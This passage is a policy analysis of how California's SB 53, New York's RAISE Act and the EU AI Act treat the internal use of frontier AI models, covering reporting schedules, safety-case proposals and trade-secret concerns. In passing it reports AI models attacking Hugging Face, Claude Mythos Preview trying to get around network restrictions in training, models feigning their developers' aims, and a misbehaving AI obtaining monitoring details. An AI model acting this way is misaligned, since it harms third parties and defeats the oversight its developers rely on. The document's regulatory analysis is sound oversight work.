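A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it manages *catastrophic risk*. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping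 the control of its developer or user.

Three of the ten subjects the framework must cover concern unreleased or internally used models. The developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. It must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

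SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of this, as Delaney and colleagues point out. But a company must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state can sue if it doesn't. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, though it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

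California's SB 53 separately requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally. The developer must do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates to the office in writing. SB 53 doesn't require the office to agree to that schedule.

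The duty to summarise "any" assessment covers only assessments the company has carried out. SB 53 does not state how often the company must assess its internal use or what an assessment must contain. Those details depend on the company's own framework.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the report further. A company doesn't have to tell Cal OES about a model that could break into a few businesses and do $50 million of damage, or about one that doubles the speed of the company's research without posing any of the listed dangers. The law's incident rules use the same definition. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that these rules did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called that a mistake.

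### Who reads the summaries

Cal OES coordinates California's response to disasters. Companies send it their summaries through a secure portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page places under the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

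SB 53 requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers, but does not require it to review the internal-use summaries. The law also gives the office no power to demand the full assessment behind a summary, or to restrict internal use if the summary is alarming.

The office's power to share the summaries is also unclear. Kwon and Casper write that California can pass reports on to other agencies, but the clause they cite covers only incident reports and reports from employees, not summaries of internal use. If a company reported that its new model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, Cal OES might want to warn federal cybersecurity officials, but it would have to work out whether it was allowed to.

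This uncertainty also affects enforcement, because only the state's Attorney General can sue a company for sending an inadequate summary, and SB 53 does not expressly give the Attorney General access to the summaries. A lawyer preparing such a case could reasonably claim a need to know, but the legislature could remove the doubt by adding a few words to the clause on sharing.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3% of global turnover. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This presumably applies to the confidential summaries as well as to public statements, so a company that lies in a summary takes some legal risk.

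There appears to be no public record of what companies have filed. The Cal OES page explains how to submit a summary but doesn't say how many have been submitted or by which companies. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about incidents, but the report doesn't have to mention internal-use summaries. A company that has followed the default schedule since the law took effect should have sent about three summaries by December 2026, but outsiders can't check whether any company has done so.

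The office could publish the number and dates of the summaries it has received without revealing anything about the models. For now, the public depends on companies that volunteer similar documents. Anthropic, for example, published a risk report in February 2026, and Delaney and colleagues modeled many of their recommendations on such reports.

### What New York adds

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to amend it. In a memorandum, she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company has yet had to send New York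 a report.

The amended text, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as bill S. 8828, copies much of SB 53 word for word. It has the same definitions of frontier model, large developer and catastrophic risk, and the same list of subjects for the framework. One small change requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, nevertheless calls some other provisions a marked departure from California's law. The table compares the parts that matter for internal use.

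| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Default schedule | every three months | every three months |
| Other schedules | company chooses a reasonable one | office must agree |
| Passing summaries to other agencies | not mentioned | office may do so |
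| Registration of developers | none | before developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| New reporting rules | not authorised for internal use | office may add them |
| Where the model must be | no geographic limit in the definition | at least partly in New York |

New York's law closes two of the gaps in California's. A company can't choose a slower schedule on its own, and the office can send summaries to other government bodies. The office must also consider sending them to the state's Attorney General, who brings the lawsuits.

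New York requires a large developer to register before it develops, releases or operates a frontier model in the state. The developer must file a statement with its business names, its offices, its significant owners and three people whom officials can contact. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without the contacts. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

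Kwon and Casper consider registration a partial answer to the circular problem that a regulator must already know whom to ask. The list will probably include few companies the regulator didn't already know about, because a company with $500 million in revenue and a model of this size is hard to overlook. The penalty is also only $365,000 a year. Registration may be most useful for funding the office, since registered companies must share its running costs. With a secure income, the office can hire people who understand what they read. SB 53 has no such levy.

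New York's power to make rules could matter even more. The New York office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would improve safety and transparency. For instance, it could prescribe a template for the summaries or require companies to attach test results. From 2028 it must also publish a yearly report, which may contain any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety, so it could include the number of summaries received. California's law lets Cal OES make rules only to accept equivalent federal incident reporting.

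The New York law is weaker in its geographic reach, since it applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Almost any commercial model will meet this test after release because New Yorkers will use it. But an unreleased model that only staff in San Francisco use, on servers in Texas, may not meet it. The limit therefore matters most for models that are never released. A company with engineers in New York would find it harder to claim that its internal model doesn't operate there.

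Illinois has also passed a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. California's early decisions about how to run its system may therefore shape practice well beyond the state, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues about both the United States and the rest of the world. If Cal OES accepts one-page summaries, companies will have little reason to send other states more.

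### How often a quarterly report comes too late

A company that reports every three months can easily start using a model internally and announce it between two reports. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the announcement, which is less than half of a three-month reporting period.

Suppose a company reports every *T* days and uses a new model internally for *W* days before announcing it. If *W* is shorter than *T*, the chance that no report falls within the period of internal use is

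P(miss) = 1 − *W*/*T*

With *W* = 42 and *T* = 91, this is 1 − 42/91, or about 54%. The authority is slightly more likely than not to hear of the model when the public does or later.

The calculation assumes that the company reports on fixed dates and is equally likely to start using the model on any day between them. It also assumes that each summary covers every model in use on the day the company sends it, and that the company sends nothing between reports. The statute does mention "written updates, as appropriate", but it is unclear whether this means updates to the summaries or only to the schedule.

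| Reporting rule | Internal use before announcement | Chance of missing every report | Longest wait for a first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 91 days | 42 days | 54% | 91 days |
| Every 91 days | 28 days | 69% | 91 days |
| Every 91 days, with summaries two weeks out of date | 42 days | 69% | 105 days |
| Every 182 days | 42 days | 77% | 182 days |
| Every 30 days | 42 days | 0% | 30 days |
| Within 14 days of first use | 42 days | 0% | 14 days |
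| Every 91 days | 91 days or more | 0% | 91 days |

A report that falls within the 42 days comes an average of 21 days before the announcement. Across all starting days, including those when the report comes too late, the authority's average head start on the public is less than ten days.

For Mythos Preview, the reporting schedule could determine whether Cal OES received a summary before or after the announcement. If Anthropic had reported at the end of each calendar quarter, its summary of 31 March 2026 would have reached Cal OES 35 days after staff first used the model, five days after Fortune published the leaked draft, and a week before the announcement. If it had reported in the middle of January, April, July and October, its summary would have arrived eight days after the announcement. Both schedules are hypothetical, because Anthropic's reporting dates aren't public.

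The assumption of a random start is probably the weakest. A company that releases models on a regular cycle might have every new model in use on a reporting date, or none of them. It could also wait to give a new model to its staff until the day after a report, when the next one would be a full three months away. But a company that wanted to be open could send a summary as soon as it began using a new model, since neither law prevents this.

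Quarterly reports work much better for models that stay internal for a long time. If a company uses a model in-house for a year, the authority should learn of it within 91 days, and after about 45 days on average, though the public may never learn of it. The state laws are therefore most useful for models that are never released, since duties triggered by release don't cover them, and least useful for models that are released quickly.

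### What the company gets to decide

A summary that arrives in time can still omit important information. Kwon and Casper identify several places where both laws let the company make the important decisions.

Neither law defines "extensively". A company has to explain how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively, but it can decide whether to measure extensive use by the number of users, the hours of use, the model's permissions or how far the company relies on its output. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a small group, then widened access after a 24-hour check. It could plausibly date extensive use from the first day, the end of the check or a later point when most of its engineers depended on the model. There may be no clear starting point, because internal use can grow gradually from an experiment to something the company depends on.

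This gap is a little narrower than Kwon and Casper suggest. The word "extensively" appears in the clause about the review but not in the clause about periodic summaries, which covers any internal use. A company therefore can't avoid the summary by arguing that only a few people use the model.

The company also writes its own criteria for when a model has been modified enough to require a new public report, and its framework must explain them. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes, connects to new tools and builds into new workflows every day in February. Each change may be trivial, but by March the system may be able to do far more than it could when assessed. Internal systems are especially prone to this because no customer needs a stable version. One assessed model can also turn into several variants that develop separately.

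The next periodic summary might reveal the change, if the company has done a new assessment. But Kwon and Casper also object that the state gets summaries rather than data. The laws don't require companies to submit test results, methods or logs of what the models did. Neither law would clearly stop a company from writing that it had assessed the risk of internal use and found it low. An official who doubted the claim would have no figures to examine, and neither law provides for independent verification.

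Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to take some of these decisions away from companies. A law could apply to any system that does important work, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards, whatever the company calls it, but officials would still have to rely on the company's description of the system. It could instead apply once a model had used a certain amount of computing power to answer internal requests. That would be easier to verify, but it could cover a harmless model that summarises meetings all day and miss a dangerous one that causes harm within an hour. A law could also use both tests, with the computing threshold as a backstop for systems that a company had wrongly described as unimportant.

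### Reporting when the risk changes

Delaney and colleagues propose a standard for internal-use reports that would go well beyond the legal minimum while satisfying the state laws and the EU's Code of Practice. They want each report to make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the company's internal use is acceptably safe. The argument has to cover misbehaving AI and malicious insiders separately, and for each the company asks three questions that a detective might ask about a suspect.

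*Means* is the ability to cause harm without getting caught. Evidence of a model's means includes its scores on hard tests of programming and research, its skill at hacking and persuasion, and whether people can still read its reasoning. *Motive* is the inclination to cause harm. A company can look for motive by giving the model a seemingly unmonitored chance to misbehave, examining its internal workings, and recording any odd behaviour during normal use. *Opportunity* depends on what the model is allowed to access and how well the company monitors it.

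For insiders, means refers to how much more an internal model helps them than public models do. Motive concerns how the company vets its staff, and opportunity concerns how many people can access the model or its weights, and under what controls.

A company can base a safety case on the absence of means, motive or opportunity. Arguments that a model lacks the means will weaken as models improve. Arguments about opportunity depend on controls that may fail, so the company must keep testing them by trying to break them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to become the most important in the long run, although it is the hardest to measure because models sometimes only pretend to share their developer's aims.

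To address the timing problem, the proposal would require a new report when the old safety case no longer holds. A company would first ask whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained with a new method that makes it harder to understand. If so, and if means, motive or opportunity has increased since the last report, the company would have 14 days to send an update. A serious unforeseen incident would also require an update. Quarterly reports would remain, to cover the small changes that Kwon and Casper worry will gradually add up.

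If this rule had applied to Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have owed a report by 10 March 2026, four weeks before the announcement. The model's hacking skills alone would have undermined any earlier argument that Anthropic's models lacked the means to do serious damage. The report could also have covered the model's occasional attempts to get around network restrictions in training, and the permissions of the coding agents that used it. Officials would still have learned of the model only after staff had started to use it, because the rule shortens the regulator's lag but doesn't give anyone outside the company a say before internal use begins.

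Under the proposal by Delaney and colleagues, a company's safety case only has to show that internal use is not meaningfully more dangerous than AI systems and other tools that are already public. This is sensible for judging one model at one time, but the baseline can change. If a rival releases a dangerous model, every other company's internal models look safer by comparison. An authority that used this standard would also need to track the total level of danger.

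The company would still decide whether its safety case had failed. But it would have to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion, state how uncertain it was, explain any missing evidence and describe its test methods in an annex. Officials would then have specific reasoning and evidence to challenge, which a bare statement that the risk is low doesn't provide.

### Asking for particular facts

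Charnock and colleagues take a more practical approach and list questions for companies to answer. The questions fall into four groups.

| Subject | Examples of what a company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | how internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research; share of internal computing power for answering requests that goes to internal models |
| Usage | which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
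| Safeguards | how the company monitors the models; whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring |
| Governance | prohibited uses; who has access; how the company responds to worrying behaviour |

If a company won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four questions: which worrying behaviours it looks for and how it plans to respond to them, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The last question is particularly good because its answer is a number that an authority can compare across companies and over time. If the share fell from 90% to 20% in a year, an official could see that something important had changed without understanding the model.

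The two proposals complement each other. In a safety case, the company explains why it thinks its use is safe, but an inconvenient fact can be hard to spot in a long argument. A list of facts is easier to check and compare, but the reader has to work out what the facts mean. Charnock and colleagues also want a report whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. They want companies to report any new kind of privileged task even if the existing safety case covers it. Otherwise, a company could start using a model to train its successor without telling anyone, on the grounds that the risk hadn't increased.

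Both proposals are of little use unless the authority knows what counts as a bad answer. Kwon and Casper therefore suggest that the law set criteria for an adequate risk assessment and specify what response is required when a company reports certain abilities or levels of risk. They would also have companies hand over the underlying data.

### AI's role in building AI

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that recent transparency laws do not focus on how far AI has automated AI research. Better summaries of catastrophic risk wouldn't necessarily fix this omission in the state laws. Information on this automation comes almost entirely from patchy voluntary releases, such as OpenAI's figures on its coding agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. Neither state law required Anthropic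 to publish that figure.

In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which would give the federal government a closer look at this work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers. The group had already argued for outside visibility in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), saying that there is no transparency if only the companies can tell whether safety standards still keep up with the most advanced models.

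This proposal would directly cover the most consequential kind of internal use. A model that speeds up research may not meet the legal definition of a catastrophic risk, even if it brings more dangerous models closer. Delaney and colleagues list measures that a company could disclose, such as how much computing power it uses for experiments that AI designed compared with those that people designed, or how much it spends on running models for research compared with researchers' salaries. OpenAI's figure of $2,400 a day for its median researcher nearly provides one of the two amounts needed for the second comparison.

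A federal recipient could also share the information with national security agencies more easily than a state office could, and a company couldn't avoid the duty by moving its work to another state. But a weak federal law could make things worse if it replaced the state laws, since SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked Congress to set a minimum and let states go further. They also asked for mandatory independent evaluations and more examination of models before both internal use and release.

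### Trade secrets, leaks, racing and cost

Charnock and colleagues accept that a report could reveal company secrets, such as a new training run long before the model's release, how a company divides its computing power, or where in training it uses AI. They would give such details only to regulators and trusted outside evaluators, and publish a high-level summary. A company could replace exact amounts of computing power with relative figures, and wait a short time before publishing how its internal and public models are related.

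Confidential reporting is a good way to protect trade secrets when companies disclose information to regulators. Kwon and Casper point out that banks, nuclear operators and drug companies already give governments confidential information. They add that an authority needs secure facilities and staff who can understand what they receive. Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold details from the public, though companies have published some of these details when it suited them, as OpenAI did with its pretraining losses.

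Leaks are more worrying when a report describes safeguards. An attacker or malicious employee who knew how a company monitored its models could look for a way around the monitoring. Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving AI system might get hold of the report. They recommend putting information about insider threats in a separate confidential annex. Companies likewise seldom publish the results of tests in which they hire people to break into their own systems.

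Charnock and colleagues distinguish between how a company trains a model to behave well, which it can usually describe safely, and the specific monitors that catch violations, which it should describe only through secure channels. Even so, every office that holds these reports is another place they could be stolen from, and a state emergency agency may be an easier target than an AI company. The best protection is to leave out what the authority doesn't need. It needs to know that a company tested its monitoring and how often the tests got past it, but it seldom needs to know how they did so.

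New York's law also appears to contain a cross-reference error. Its exemption from public disclosure refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a slip, because the law elsewhere calls the summaries confidential, but New York should still correct it before the first reports arrive.

Disclosure could also make companies race. If one company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power from customers to its own research, rivals might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would again keep such figures out of public reports. That should reduce the danger considerably, but the public would miss one of the clearest signs of a change in the pace of AI research. As a compromise, the authority could publish combined figures for several companies after a delay. But there are so few large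 developers that each could subtract its own figures and guess at the others'.

The cost of reporting is harder to judge, since Charnock and colleagues did not estimate it. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to make an inventory of its internal models. Later reports would draw on tests and documents that the company already produces. Delaney and colleagues would let companies reuse recent evaluations and send a short report when little has changed. Both arguments are plausible for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI, one of these companies, had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company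 wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards".

Requiring frequent reports may lower their quality as well as cost money. Charnock and colleagues concede that companies might rush reports if every significant change required a new one. Anthropic's first account of its models' break-ins was rushed. A short first notice within 14 days, followed by a full safety case some weeks later, would reduce the pressure to rush.

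The hardest problem is that a duty to report bad news can discourage a company from looking for it. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about public disclosure, and note that confidential reviews can make companies less defensive. Confidentiality doesn't entirely remove the incentive to avoid looking, because a company may fear the regulator more than the press. SB 53 makes this worse by requiring summaries only of assessments the company has done, so a company that assesses less has less to report. The remedy is to require a minimum set of assessments, including tests of the company's own monitoring, for any frontier model in internal use. California would probably need to amend its law to do this, while New York's office could try to use its rulemaking power.

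## Whether EU law covers models that are never sold

California and New York wrote internal use into their laws. The EU's AI Act doesn't clearly mention it, so lawyers have to work out from the Act's definitions whether a company has any duties for a model that only its own staff use. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question and examines the relevant clauses one by one.

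The Act distinguishes a *model*, the trained network itself, from a *system*, which combines a model with the software, tools and permissions it needs to do anything useful. Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that place a system on the EU market or "put it into service", but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. The duties for systemic-risk models attach to the model, so a company that never sells one has the obvious defence that it has placed nothing on any market.

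### The argument for coverage

Pistillo's best answer to this defence goes through the system that a company builds around its model.

1. Under Article 3(11), a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union". The Act doesn't define "supply", but other EU product laws treat it as making something available. A company that gives its staff in the EU access to its own system has therefore put that system into service.
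2. Recital 97, a paragraph in the Act's explanatory preamble, deals with companies that build their own model into their own system. Once the company puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
3. Frontier developers nearly always use their models this way. A bare set of weights can't edit code or launch an experiment. It needs tools, permissions and computing power, and adding these creates a system.
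4. The company has therefore placed its model on the market by using it, and must meet the duties for general-purpose models, including those for systemic risk if the model is powerful enough.

Pistillo also considers a more direct argument that the Act covers internal use. Article 3(10) covers supply for use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", and the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation defines a similar phrase to include goods that a trader uses in its own business. If the Act's phrase is read the same way, a company could place a model on the market simply by using it in its own business. Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the words' natural meaning. It would also remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, which the Act defines separately.

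The Act's purpose gives some further support for covering internal models. If the Act excluded internal general-purpose models, it could cover a company's in-house use of a weak, specialised model but not of its most capable model. However, Pistillo concedes that the Act's duties for general-purpose models are arguably a lighter version of those for systems, so lawmakers may have accepted this result.

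Kwon and Casper also read the "own use" clause as suggesting that the Act covers internal systems. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act's scope. Andrš starts from the attack on Hugging Face, in which an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI's technical report. If the Act doesn't cover such models, its duties to assess and reduce risk may not have applied to that model.

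### The argument from the wording

The strongest objection to the four steps is that the second uses a recital to add something the drafters left out. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting *systems* into service, but not models, and EU courts don't let a recital override an article. Pistillo relies on this rule to reject a broad reading of Recital 109, which seems to offer a wider research exemption than the articles do. A company could use the same rule against Recital 97. The best reply is that Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means without contradicting Article 2(1)(a), and the EU's Court of Justice has accepted that recitals can help to interpret a rule. This reply is plausible, but no court has yet tested it on the AI Act.

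Another sentence in Recital 97, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote, could exempt a good deal of internal use. Under it, a company has no duties for its own model if it uses the model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. But these conditions would be pointless if the Act never covered internal use, so the sentence also implies that the Act covers some of it.

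According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, placing a model on the market includes using it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The law firm Freshfields lists internal processes among the guidelines' examples, along with cloud services and mobile apps. A company that wants to keep an internal model outside the AI Act will probably have to argue about what "essential" means, because the Commission has already rejected the claim that internal use never counts.

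### The research exclusions

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company has built and uses specifically for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". An AI company might say that this describes its research agents, but Pistillo thinks the exclusion is much narrower. The word "sole" means that a model that also does other work doesn't qualify, and Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once the company puts the resulting system into service.

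Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, to separate the two kinds of research. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to full-scale production. Applied to AI, this distinction would exempt a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave so that they could study the fault, but not an agent that makes the company's training runs more efficient.

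Pistillo admits that the comparison is imperfect. CERN's Large Hadron Collider is clearly science, but it is not laboratory scale. Scientific research also has a broader meaning in EU data protection law, where it includes technological development and privately funded work. If a court adopted that meaning, AI companies could claim the exclusion for much of what their internal models do. The phrase "AI systems *or* AI models" may also create a loophole, since a company might build a research-only system around a general-purpose model and claim that the exclusion applies.

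Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that a company carries out on a model or system before putting it into service or on the market. Unlike Article 2(6), which concerns work done *with* a model, it concerns work done *on* one. Pistillo reads the exclusion as ending when staff start using the system for real work. That moment can be hard to identify. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview while the company was still adjusting the model's training, and a company in that position could describe months of useful work as testing. Officials could not prove otherwise without knowing what the model had been doing.

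### Where the staff and the code are

The Act can apply to a company based anywhere if there is some link to the EU. Under Article 3(11), the company's own use has to be "in the Union". Article 2(1)(b) covers *deployers* (those who use a system) if they are established or located in the EU. An American company's engineers in Paris would be covered even if their colleagues in California had built the system.

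Article 2(1)(c) goes further and covers a system used entirely outside the EU if somebody uses its output in the EU. Pistillo's example is a foreign developer whose internal system does AI research abroad and whose European staff then use the results. But this rule applies to systems and doesn't mention models. The Act's heaviest duties for systems concern listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and writing software isn't one of them. The systemic-risk duties would apply only if the model also counted as being on the EU market.

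The Commission tightened the link to the EU in its final guidelines. They specify the European market in every example of placing a model on the market, which the draft did not do consistently, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Pistillo notes that it remains unclear how courts will interpret either "in the Union" or "on the Union market".

In a hypothetical case, a company in San Francisco trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, builds it into a coding agent, and never releases either. Its staff use the agent, which runs on servers in California, to write the company's own software. The table shows how changing these facts might change whether EU law covers the model.

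| Situation | For coverage | Against coverage | Likely result for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only staff in California use the agent and its code | no link to the EU | no use, output or sale in the EU | not covered |
| Engineers in Dublin also use the agent | "own use in the Union", then Recital 97 | a recital can't extend an article; the process may not be essential | probably covered |
| Engineers in Dublin use the code but not the agent | output used in the EU | the output rule covers systems only | probably not covered |
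| The code runs a chatbot that the company sells in Europe | internal process essential to a product for third parties | the model itself never leaves California | uncertain |
| The company built and uses the agent only to study deception in AI | none, if this really is its only purpose | Article 2(6) | not covered |

The chatbot case matters most because the largest American developers sell products in Europe. The company could argue that the agent isn't essential because its engineers could write the code themselves, but that would be hard to believe if AI wrote about 90% of the code, as Anthropic's chief executive has said of his company. A better defence is that the model never left California. The Commission defines placing on the market as making a model available on the EU market for the first time, so it would have to explain how the model had been available there. The company could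 make the same argument if it used the agent to help train a new model and then sold that new model in Europe.

The Dublin case is easier for the Commission, but it gives companies a reason to keep their newest models from European staff, because they could then avoid the strongest argument for coverage. This would make those engineers less productive without making the models safer. A developer with most of its staff in the EU, such as the French company Mistral, would find this much harder to do.

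### Duties before release under the Code of Practice

Companies that plan to sell a model in Europe can't ignore its internal use, whether or not EU law covers models that stay in-house. Pistillo treats this as a separate issue because Article 55 and the EU's Code of Practice require developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks before and after release. Independent experts wrote the Code, which is voluntary, and in 2025 the Commission and representatives of the member states confirmed that companies could use it to show that they comply with the Act.

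The Code, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires each company to write a Framework describing how it assesses and reduces systemic risk from the models it is developing, selling or using. The company must confirm the Framework within four weeks of sending its training notice, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

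Under Measure 1.2, the company assesses risk continuously throughout the model's life. It runs quick tests at trigger points it chooses, which might depend on training compute, the number of users, or the tools the model can access. Such trigger points would suit internal use well. For instance, a company could decide to retest a model before letting it launch training runs. A full risk assessment is mandatory only before the company places the model on the market, and later if certain changes occur.

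Delaney and colleagues point out that the Code also defines "use" to include a company's use of its own model. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Measure 4.2 allows a company to continue developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, the Code calls for keeping the model off the market or restricting its availability, adding safeguards, and assessing the model again. These steps don't include suspending internal use, although the general rule implies it.

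The most informative document is the *Model Report*. In it, the company describes the model's abilities and training, and explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and when that explanation would stop being valid. Measure 7.1 requires the company to describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. The company must also describe any versions it uses and how their risks and safeguards differ, which should reveal a staff-only version with fewer safeguards than the one customers get. Under Measure 7.3, the company describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

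All this would be useful to an official trying to understand internal use, but the company doesn't have to submit the report until it is about to place the model on the market. This is because the Code is a way of complying with the Act, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models are triggered by placing a model on the market. There is also a practical reason to wait, since the report has to justify a decision about a particular model and its safeguards, and both may change every week during training.

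Measure 7.6 requires the company to keep the report up to date. Kwon and Casper point out that the company must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but that the company decides what counts as a material change to its safety justification. An unreleased model may have no original report to update.

### What the AI Office receives about an internal model

The AI Office can therefore know a lot about how a company uses a model it sells, but very little about a better model the company keeps to itself.

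| Document | Model the company sells in the EU | Model the company keeps in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Training notice | required | required only if the Act covers the model |
| Framework | describes the company's general procedures | the same, usually without details of the particular model |
| Model Report | required before market placement | none, unless internal use counts as market placement |
| Updates to the report | required after material changes | none without an original report |
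| Reports on other models | may describe related models | may mention it as a tool for developing a model on sale |

The Framework is general, but it must include forecasts, which make it more useful. For each systemic risk for which it has defined levels, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its existing models have reached. If a company forecast that it would reach the next level of cyber risk within three months, the AI Office would have a reason to ask questions. However, the forecast can be a range of dates or a probability, and it doesn't have to name the model.

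If an internal model produces the training data for one that the company sells in Europe, as in the last row of the table, an honest report on the second model should say something about the first. The Code also lets a company cover several models in one report when it can't explain how it handles one without describing the others.

If Pistillo's reading is correct, giving European staff access to a model inside a system would count as placing it on the market, so the Model Report would be due before they first used it. If any of the staff who received Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 had been in the EU, its report would have been due by that day, six weeks before the public announcement. The gap could be longer for other models. Pistillo cites METR's finding that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. There appears to be no public sign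 that any company submits its reports on this basis.

### Who has signed the Code

Most of the leading Western developers have signed the code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains all the measures on internal use. None of the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, is on the list.

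Meta declined to sign the Code, arguing that it could harm AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Meta must still obey the Act and persuade the Commission that its own methods of complying are adequate. This leaves more room for argument about internal use, because the Code spells out duties that the Act states only in general terms. It matters particularly for Meta, which can use an unreleased model to run its social networks as well as to do research.

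### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

For the first year after the duties began, the AI Office offered to work with signatories and treated those that had not fully complied as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and have them recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Stan adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict their availability. Euronews concluded in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) that Brussels was now the world's top AI regulator.

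That description fits models on sale better than internal ones. A company with no plans to sell a model has little reason to fear a recall or a market ban. A fine based on global turnover would hurt, but the Commission would first have to establish that the Act covered the model. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that rejects its view of internal processes risks having to defend itself in court.

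No AI Office decision or investigation specifically about internal use appears to be public, so the guidelines and the FAQ are the clearest official statements. The Hugging Face attack might have produced a test case. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the attack, but that future incidents may fall outside this requirement.

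The AI Office could learn about internal models without first establishing that EU law covers them. It can ask a company about a model on sale in Europe, including which other models the company used to help write its code, generate its training data or test it. The answers would reveal the most important internal models, at least at companies that use them to build their products.

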